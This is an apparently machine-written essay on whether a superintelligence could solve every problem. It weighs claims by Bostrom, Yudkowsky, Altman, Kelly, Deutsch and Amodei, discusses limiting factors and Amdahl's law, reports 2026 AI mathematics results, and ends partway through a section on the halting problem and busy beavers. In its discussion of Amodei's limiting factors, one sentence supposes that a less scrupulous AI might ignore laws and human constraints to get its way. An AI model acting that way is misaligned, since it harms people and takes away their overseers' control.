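# Could a superintelligence solve every problem?

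## What the claim says and who makes it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. He left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. His definition requires breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess, does not qualify. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

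People who write about superintelligence have often said it could solve any problem, including disease, ageing, climate change and interstellar travel. The idea began with futurists, and people who run AI companies have since included it in their public promises.

Whether the claim is true depends partly on what kind of mind its proponents mean. Bostrom's definition sets only a minimum, so a superintelligence could outclass every living scientist and still have gaps in its knowledge, make mistakes or run out of time. Some arguments require an unbounded intelligence, meaning an idealised mind with no limit on its knowledge, reasoning or foresight. Any problem that an unbounded intelligence could not solve would also be beyond a superintelligence, but a superintelligence might also fail at problems that an unbounded intelligence could solve.

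It is easy to confuse superintelligence with great power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, summarised Bostrom's later book on the subject as predicting an "almost omnipotent" superintelligence. Bostrom's 2003 paper partly supports that reading, since he thought the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to "bring about almost any possible outcome". But he did not define superintelligence by its power. He inferred that power from its superior planning and from the technologies it could develop, which would still have to be built.

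### Three strengths of the claim

Advocates make three versions of the claim and seldom say which one they mean. The unrestricted version is that a superintelligence solves every problem. The qualified version is that it solves every problem that has a solution. The comparative version is only that it solves far more problems than humans can, and sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to the unrestricted claim in 1996. He wrote that there are "no hard problems, only problems that are hard to a certain level of ...". He argued that a small increase in intelligence would turn some problems from impossible to obvious, and that a substantial increase would do the same for all of them. Tim Urban quoted the passage on his blog Wait But Why in 2015, citing Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* as the source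 in his notes.

The first half of the thought is hard to deny. How hard a problem is depends on who is working on it, and long division that defeats a child of six is routine for a child of twelve. But it does not follow that every problem becomes easy at some level of intelligence. Some may be hard at every level, and the example of the children gives no way to tell which. Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he also described solving complex, novel problems as a kind of fun that even greatly enhanced minds need never exhaust, which fits poorly with the slogan. If he was right, a greater mind would find today's hard problems obvious and then meet hard ones of its own.

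Urban himself went nearly as far. He wrote that a superintelligence "would likely be able to solve every problem in humanity". In his account, it would invent better sources of energy to end carbon emissions, then find a way to remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air. It would cure cancer, assemble meat from raw molecules and ship it around the world. Debates about economic policy, and even about ethics, would be "painfully obvious" to it. Most of these feats need machinery as well as ideas, and Urban assumes the machinery by giving his superintelligence "all the technology superintelligence would know how to create". Knowing how to create a technology is different from having it, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

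Bostrom was more careful. He found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence "could not either solve or at least help us solve", which is a much weaker claim than that it could solve every problem. When he wrote that it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, he meant a superintelligence that already had advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. His list of technologies that it would probably develop is still bold, and includes self-reproducing interstellar probes, an end to ageing, the copying of human minds into computers and the revival of people frozen after death. He thought a superintelligence would answer ethical questions more accurately than humans, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. His position is somewhere between the qualified and the comparative claim.

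The best-known recent version comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days" (Altman, 2024). PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* quoted him as listing "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" among the triumphs to come.

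Discovering physics is mostly a theoretical problem, which is solved once somebody has the answer or the method, although finding it may take experiments. Establishing a space colony is a practical problem, so even with complete and correct plans, somebody still has to build the colony. Altman also thought that intelligence would need other things alongside it. He credited the progress so far partly to vast commitments of resources, and he said shared prosperity would depend on cheap computing power and a broad distribution of the benefits.

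### The dispute of November 2026

For most of this history, superintelligence was in the future. Some prominent people think that changed on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's AI model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk, answering a joke about the proof, declared on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). He also welcomed readers to the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines far surpass people and technology accelerates beyond anything seen before. El Cronista (2026) noted that he neither named the model he meant nor offered specific evidence.

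Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He asked, in effect, why there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, in which a car drives itself in all conditions without human help. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot could come close to doing what an 8-year-old does with no prior training.

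NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected some of the objections from other users. One pointed out that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. Another said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers, however one defines level 5. Both are fair points about cars, and the first seriously weakens the comparison of 20 hours with billions, but they are less effective against the point about robots.

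LeCun was at least asking the right question by Bostrom's definition, which requires breadth. Proving one theorem, however great, does not establish breadth any more than winning a chess title did. Musk's side can answer that the models that now do mathematics also write software and find security flaws, which Deep Blue could not do. So the argument has moved from whether machines have any general ability to how much of human ability "practically every field" must cover.

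That same weekend, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that what still keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "no longer intelligence". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as listing "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as what is missing. He expected AI to vastly outperform the best humans and to contribute more than anyone else to progress in nearly every field. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also regarded AI research as much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. Still, his diagnosis implies that progress can depend on something other than intelligence. The usual term for this is a limiting factor, which means whatever holds progress back when more intelligence no longer helps, such as time, data, energy or consent.

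LeCun's examples suggest a different diagnosis. If intelligence includes learning quickly from the physical world, a system that needs billions of hours of data to learn a skill a teenager learns in twenty may be short of intelligence itself. Wang would presumably say it lacks know-how. The disagreement matters a great deal for forecasts, but less for the question of what any intelligence could do, because an unbounded intelligence has by definition whatever LeCun thinks is missing, and one can still ask what would limit it.

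### Five obstacles

In *On Doing the Impossible*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a useful distinction between two ways people use the word "impossible". Sometimes they have a mathematical proof that the thing cannot happen, given certain axioms. Far more often they mean "I can't see any way to do that". Looking back on his years of work on AI, he admits that he had always used the word in the second sense, and that he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem.

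Logic alone can show that some tasks are impossible, whatever the laws of physics. Suppose a host wants each of thirteen guests to shake hands with exactly three of the others. Adding up each guest's handshakes gives thirty-nine, but this counts every handshake twice, so the total would have to be even. The task is therefore logically impossible, and no amount of intelligence will find a way to do it. This one example is enough to refute the unrestricted claim that a superintelligence could solve every problem. A superintelligence could prove that the task is impossible, which has some value, but that counts as solving the problem only if "solving" includes showing that it cannot be done.

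Other tasks involve no contradiction but are physically impossible because they would break the laws of nature. Leaving the refrigerator door open to cool a closed kitchen, for example, makes the kitchen warmer, because the refrigerator releases all the heat it takes in, plus the heat from the electricity it uses. Yudkowsky's own example was a perpetual motion machine made of gears, which he counted as provably impossible, taking known physics as the axioms. That conclusion is only as certain as the physics. The physicist Richard Feynman, in a passage that Urban quotes, said of perpetual motion that either it is absolutely impossible or the laws are wrong. A superintelligence might conceivably discover that some law is wrong, though it could not discover that thirty-nine is even. But nobody can count on such a discovery in advance, and the superintelligence might just as well find that the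 law holds more strictly than people had hoped.

The optimists' case is strongest when something is possible but nobody knows how to do it. Suppose a grandmother dies without writing down the recipe for her soup. The soup is clearly possible, since she made it every Sunday, but her family doesn't know the method. Yudkowsky argues that people who say "I can't see any way" to solve a problem like this are describing their own confusion and not the world, and that those who spend years on such a problem often find it less forbidding than it looked. Failing to see a way doesn't prove that there is none, but it isn't evidence that there is one either. Most of the things people hope for from superintelligence have never been done, so there is no past success, as there is with the soup, to show that they are possible.

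Another kind of difficulty is carrying out a known solution. A roofer may know exactly how to fix a leaking roof, but it will keep leaking until somebody pays for the tiles, waits for a dry day and does the work. A more intelligent roofer might work faster or need fewer tiles. Economists and AI researchers use the term "returns to intelligence" for how much faster or better a task gets done when the one doing it is more intelligent. These returns can be small when most of the delay comes from weather and money. The example also shows an ambiguity in the qualified claim. If a problem "has a solution" as soon as a correct method exists, the roof counts as solved while it still leaks. If it counts as solved only when the leak stops, finding the method is just part of the work. And if "has a solution" means only that a perfect mind could solve the problem, the claim is true by definition and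 therefore uninformative.

In other cases, people dispute the goal itself. Suppose a brother and sister inherit a house, and he wants to sell it while she wants to live in it. Better information may help, and a mediator may find a bargain that neither had thought of, but no fact about the house determines whose wish should prevail. Bostrom's condition that ethical questions must have correct answers applies here. He also suggested that a superintelligence could estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memory and more intelligence. That would settle the matter only if the brother and sister would eventually agree. A superintelligence with superb social skills might persuade one of them to change their mind, but the two could also dispute whether that would solve the problem or only remove one side of the disagreement.

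Seven problems make good test cases for the claim: open mathematical questions, prediction, eternal life, interstellar travel, a crewed mission to Mars, climate countermeasures and conflict with humans. Advocates of superintelligence have promised several of these outright, including Bostrom's interstellar probes and Altman's repaired climate. The problems also face different obstacles, ranging from a mathematical proof of impossibility to other people's refusal to cooperate.

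## The argument that complete knowledge would close the gap between theory and practice

The example of the roofer and the leak suggests that knowing what to do is different from getting it done. A believer in unlimited intelligence can reply that this roofer doesn't know enough. A better-informed roofer would know which afternoon will stay dry, which supplier has cheap tiles left over and how to talk the owner into paying. Since each extra piece of knowledge brings the repair closer, the believer could conclude that complete knowledge would close the gap between knowing and doing.

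Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. Plans fail in practice only because the planner did not know some fact or some consequence.
2. An unbounded intelligence would lack no such knowledge.
3. Whoever knows which action brings about a result can bring it about.

If all three premises are true, every practical problem becomes a theoretical one for an unbounded intelligence, which could solve it by thinking alone. Few people have made the argument in exactly this form, but well-known writers have defended claims similar to each premise.

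### Failure as ignorance

In *On the Common Saying* (1793), the philosopher Immanuel Kant attacked the proverb that something may be true in theory but is of no use in practice. He imagined an engineer who looks down on mechanics, and an artilleryman who looks down on ballistics, because real machines and shots don't behave as the theory predicts. A theory that ignores air resistance does predict badly. It gives a cannonball fired at 400 metres a second a range of up to about 16 kilometres, and no cannon of Kant's day came close to that. The remedy is to add a theory of air resistance, just as the engineer needs to add a theory of friction. Kant thought the trouble in such cases was "not enough theory".

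Kant did not think that more theory would always be enough, though. A theory consists of general rules, and somebody has to recognise that a case falls under one of them, which he called judgment. He argued that judgment cannot always come from a rule, because one would then need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. He mentioned physicians who did well in their studies but are at a loss when they have to give an expert opinion. A doctor might know everything in the textbooks about appendicitis and still not recognise it in a patient.

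So a plan can fail even when the planner knows every relevant rule. A defender of the argument can answer that the doctor still did not know what was wrong with this patient. If "knowledge" covers particular facts as well as general rules, poor judgment is a kind of ignorance, and an unbounded intelligence is free of it by definition. A real superintelligence might still have poor judgment, and if Kant was right, more rules alone would not give it good judgment. He also thought that people can sometimes complete a theory only through further experiments and experience, and that a good farmer may have learned the missing part without being able to put it into words.

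The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Kant. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he proposes that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. When people try to improve something and fail, he writes, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". He illustrates this with an old story in which a tyrannical king condemns a man to death, and the man wins a year's delay by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The man explains to a fellow prisoner that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also persuade the king to repeal the law, escape, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. The bars are the prisoner's immediate problem, but Deutsch thinks the ultimate one is that he doesn't yet know which of these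 will work.

The story is persuasive because the prisoner has a year. If he had ten minutes, a bare cell and a guard who spoke another language, he might learn only that there was no way out, even with complete knowledge. He would not try any plan that was going to fail, but he would still hang. Knowing everything protects a planner from surprises but does not guarantee that any plan will succeed. The premise can be defended by saying that he should have known earlier not to offend the king, or that people who try something and fail did not know that it would fail. Interpreted that broadly, the premise is nearly always true, but it no longer gives any reason to think that a workable plan exists.

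### Thinking and finding out

The unbounded intelligence in this argument knows everything by definition, just as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace stipulated an intellect that knew the position of every particle. The definition doesn't establish whether any real mind could come close, which depends on how minds acquire knowledge.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks believers in superintelligence get this badly wrong. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he asked readers to suppose that a smarter-than-human AI appears on February 12, 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He quoted an enthusiast who imagined the AI taking over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spending a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emailing orders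 to a dozen laboratories. In that account, a courier delivers proteins two days later that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced ones.

He used the word "thinkism" for the enthusiasts' mistake of confusing intelligence with work. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to run experiments, and an experiment on a living thing takes days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

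Kelly was guessing about what the existing papers contain. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to him, collects cases in which people had everything they needed for a discovery but failed to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight took place in 1783. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a more recent case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The balloon is the better example, because biologists spent part of the CRISPR delay on experiments that showed what it does and how, and a cleverer biologist would have needed those results too.

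Kelly's critics also deny that experiments have to be slow. According to *Think Twice*, a superintelligence could run them faster, run many at once, learn more from each one and choose better ones. One laboratory robot already tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A researcher could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell inside a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

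Running experiments side by side saves time, but it can't shorten a single slow experiment or a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A gardener who wants to know whether a new kind of pear tree will still bear fruit after ten years has to wait ten years, whether he plants one tree or a thousand. The wait gets shorter only if something measurable in the sapling predicts the answer, and somebody has to discover that too.

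A fast enough computer might simulate the tree instead. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argued that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He is probably right about complete simulations, but people seldom need one. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without modelling every rock on the Moon. It is harder to know what can safely be left out, and for a tree or a body, researchers usually have to check that against the real thing.

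One step of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since partly come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Amodei points out that it succeeded where decades of careful physics modelling had not. Better analysis of existing data produced a result that won a Nobel Prize, but AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that laboratory scientists had spent decades measuring. The scenario also had a courier deliver self-assembling machines two days later, which has not happened.

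### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known case for the view that a great mind would need very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as binary digits, and after a month and a half they have 4,194,304 of them. The sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 digits, so they realise that it forms a grid. After years of work, their leading theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, and they compare the two to work out how the objects move. They learn from the third how the motion changes, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

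Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. In Yudkowsky's view, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely theory. He had in mind an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which gives every possible theory a probability and adjusts the probabilities after each observation.

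Yudkowsky himself states a limit on how fast such a reasoner can learn. On average, one bit (binary digit) can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore narrow 1,024 equally likely theories down to one, and twenty can do the same for about a million. A single uncompressed frame of webcam video contains millions of bits, so this limit by itself rules out very little. But Yudkowsky also grants that repeated information counts only once, and that a bit provides no information about an unrelated quantity.

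*Think Twice* cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to describe. They could recognise him from so little data because they already knew what he looked like, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about ten bits. Someone who had never seen a picture of Napoleon would have learned almost nothing about his face from the portrait.

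The fullest reply to the apple passage is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023). titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room would reveal hardly more than a Game Boy camera. A video of falling apples is limited in a similar way. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for the distance is ten times smaller because the calculation omits dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, a 160-kilogram ball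 and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

The video also fits rival explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert the same pull on everything. titotal thinks these are simpler than an unseen planet 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, though, because Einstein reached general relativity partly by reasoning that someone in a small closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that took the spaceship seriously might already be heading towards the same theory. Readers who discussed titotal's post also disagreed about which theory of gravity is simpler. One argued that quantum theory practically forces gravity to look like Einstein's version, and the reply was that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write.

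Even a mind that had thought of general relativity could not tell from the apple whether the theory was true. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found with telescopes. titotal also tricked readers by asking them to work out physics from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass. Both were computer graphics made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

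Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would think of the right theory, whereas the argument about complete knowledge requires a planner that knows which theory is right. The humans in his story also get more help than its moral suggests. They outwit the aliens partly by reading the aliens' physics papers and learning from the aliens' experiments, and they trick an alien into mixing the vials for them. titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more data than two or three frames. It could read almost everything people have recorded, and nobody knows how many discoveries that record already contains.

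### Knowing how and having the means

A person can know which action would bring about a result and still be unable to take it. Someone locked out of a flat knows that turning the key would open the door, but the key is inside on the kitchen table. One can repair the premise that such knowledge is enough by counting only actions the person can take now, but the premise is then much weaker, because there may be no such action.

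In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that every conceivable transformation of physical objects, such as turning air and water into trees or raw materials into a radio telescope, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. Suppose that no law forbade some transformation, but no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone knew. That failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch says that all regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that none did.

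A sceptic can question whether every regularity has an explanation, but a more common complaint is that Deutsch's principle is empty. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* reduces it to the statement that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. The same essay answers that Deutsch is making a claim about barriers, which seems fair. His principle rules out any limit on human progress beyond the ordinary laws of physics. In *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007), he denied that those laws contain any "anthropocentric spite". That is a substantial claim, and people who call a problem hopeless without naming the law that forbids a solution should take it seriously.

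But Deutsch applies the principle to transformations "in a given time with given resources", so knowledge may not be enough here and now. Opening the locked door in five seconds with bare hands may be physically impossible, but opening it within an hour is achievable with a telephone and money for a locksmith. A mind could know everything and still find that almost everything it wanted was physically impossible in the next five seconds. Deutsch says that people may know in theory how to remove an evil but not yet have the time or resources, which he calls wealth, to do it. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he adds that a task can count as possible even if nothing ever performs it.

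David Deutsch expects wealth to matter less in the end because of a machine he describes in *Constructor Theory*. People could program this machine, a universal constructor, to carry out any task the laws of nature allow. He finds it plausible that such a machine could exist, since robots could build other robots. Once people had one, he argues, wealth would consist almost entirely of knowledge, so anyone with the right program for a roof could have the roof.

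If Deutsch is right, knowing how to do something would come much closer to being able to do it than it does today. But nobody has built a universal constructor, and ordinary factories would have to make the first one. It would also need raw materials, energy and time to do its work. Deutsch is asking what is possible, so these limits hardly matter to his argument, but they matter a great deal to anyone who expects a superintelligence to solve a problem by a particular date.

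### What runs out when intelligence does not

Amodei asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. This would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He disagrees both with people who expect it to transform the world within days and with people who expect it to add very little because society and the supply of data set the pace. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust", he writes, but he can also think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

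Amodei takes his method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei similarly asks what would run short if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five limiting factors and suggests how more intelligence might help with most of them.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What more intelligence could change |
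|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, so experiments on them take time | New methods could replace some experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | It could speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under one another's gravity can be chaotic | Very little; even a powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead |
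| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments | It could help to improve the trial system or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

Missing data and intrinsic complexity limit what a mind can know, while physical laws and human constraints limit what it can do with its knowledge. The speed of the outside world limits both, since it slows experiments and construction. Unlike the other limits, the human constraints depend partly on what the AI wants. Amodei assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way, but a less scrupulous one might ignore some of these constraints.

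Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first. Over time, he thinks, intelligence would find ways around them, though some might never disappear and the laws of physics would not change. His view is much closer to Deutsch's than it first appears, because both think knowledge can eventually overcome most obstacles. Amodei also considers how long that would take.

### Ninety weeks of thinking and ten of waiting

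Even a small amount of waiting can matter a lot. *Interesting shallow round up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, somebody still has to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks 10 times as fast, the thinking takes 9 weeks and the whole project 19, so it finishes about 5.3 times as fast. At 100 times the speed, the thinking takes less than a week and the project just under 11, which is about 9.2 times as fast. With infinitely fast thinking, the 10 weeks of waiting remain, and the project is exactly 10 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

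speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. As *s* grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), so the share of time spent waiting sets the ceiling. The ceiling is 100 if thinking takes 99 percent of the time, but 1.25 if it takes 20 percent. Kelly suspects thinking may be a small part of science. His critics believe its share is large, or that the waiting can be shortened more than he supposes.

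Amodei argues that intelligence can also shorten the waiting, which the formula treats as fixed. A more intelligent researcher can design better experiments, learn more from each one and invent instruments that give answers sooner. If the waiting in the example falls from 10 weeks to 5, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20, and at one week it reaches 100. Once thinking takes almost no time, any further gain has to come from waiting less. Amodei guesses that discoveries in biology could come at least 10 times as fast. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

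In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AIs will be only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, and gives no argument that progress would stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that AI would probably be used to build better AI, but he expects this to have less effect than people imagine because other factors would limit the result. The arithmetic supports him on speed, since going from thinking 100 times as fast to thinking infinitely fast would save less than one week in the 100-week project. A far greater mind would make a large difference only if it needed far fewer experiments, say ten where a lesser one needs a thousand. *Think Twice* suggests this could happen, but nobody yet knows how often.

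An unbounded intelligence would not need to run experiments, because it already knows how each one would turn out. Suppose that 8 of the 10 weeks of practical work go on finding out what works and 2 on building the thing. The intelligence would skip those 8 weeks as well as the 90 weeks of thinking, so the project would take 2 weeks instead of 100, making it 50 times as fast. It might shorten the building work a little by choosing the fastest-setting cement, but it would still have to wait for the cement to set.

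## Open questions in mathematics and computation

Mathematicians need hardly any equipment, do not need permission, and do not have to wait for slow physical processes, so open questions in mathematics are about as close to purely theoretical as problems get. If intelligence alone can solve problems anywhere, it should be able to do so here, and it solved a great many during 2026.

### What AI proved in 2026

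The most famous of them is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some that are easy to find, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one straight line. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and if the conjecture is true, the primes never stray far from their expected frequency. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had found a related result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge then worked with Claude for about six weeks on the proof that led Musk to declare that superintelligence had arrived. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that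 independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after Alpöge announced it. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One was in linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when every limit is a simple sum, such as deciding how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with limited flour and oven hours. Older methods with a guarantee of speed could take more steps when the numbers had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of products and limits, and grows no faster than a fixed power of that number.

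OpenAI's model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The bakery's possible plans form a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides that usually has many dimensions. The conjecture was that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of such a solid. The simplex method, which planners have used since the 1940s, finds the best plan by moving along the edges from corner to corner, so the disproof means that no version of the method can be fast in every case. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had already shown that fairly short routes always exist if they can also cut through the inside.

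The broadest evidence is OpenAI's release of October 6, which contained 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. These results came from limited effort. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that most problems got a single prompt and that each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed on. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the other 3,600 are much harder or could have been solved on a second try. Some probably could have been, since the October release included only a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis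 within seven weeks.

On December 4 OpenAI released what it says is a disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. UA.News' *OpenAI twierdzi, że obaliło gładką hipotezę Poincarégo* describes infinitely many spaces that have the shape of a four-dimensional sphere but cannot be smoothly transformed into one another.

The comparative claim that AI solves far more problems than people would have solved alone, and sooner, now looks right, at least in mathematics. This isn't enough to support the stronger claims, because each of these problems had an answer that somebody could prove in a finite number of steps, and logicians have known since the 1930s that some questions have no such answer.

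### The halting problem

Some computer programs stop and others run forever, and it is often hard to tell which a given program will do. Suppose a program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program stops only if the conjecture is false. Mathematicians can put the Riemann hypothesis in the same form. A general method for telling which programs stop would settle both, along with many other conjectures, and using it would take no ingenuity.

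Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. In a modern form, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Checker always gives the correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A programmer can then write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If Checker's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
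3. Now the programmer runs Contrary on its own text. If Checker's answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Checker is wrong either way, although it was supposed to be always right. So no such program can exist.

Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. His proof applies even to a checking program that a superintelligence spent a million years writing and that runs on a computer with unlimited memory. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and it doesn't identify any particular program whose behavior must remain unknown. Each program either halts or runs forever, and somebody may well find out which.

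The same limit also applies to questions about equations. The equation x² + y² = 5 has a solution in whole numbers (1 and 2), while x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given equation of this general type has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such method exists, as Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025) recounts, and two groups of mathematicians have since proved a broader version of the result.

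A defender of unbounded intelligence can answer, without contradiction, that the mind in the argument is not a program and simply knows which programs halt. Turing later considered machines that could consult an "oracle" for answers no program could work out. But suppose that Contrary consults this mind instead of Checker. If the mind answers "halts", Contrary loops forever, and if it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. If the mind refuses to answer, Contrary waits forever, and the mind would know this but could not tell Contrary without making it false.

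### Busy beavers and the limits of proof

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a contest. Contestants write programs for a Turing machine, a very simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a table of rules. The tape starts blank, and a program's size is its number of states, which is roughly the number of rows in the table. Of all the programs with *n* states that eventually stop, the one that runs longest is the busy beaver, and BB(*n*) is the number of steps it takes.

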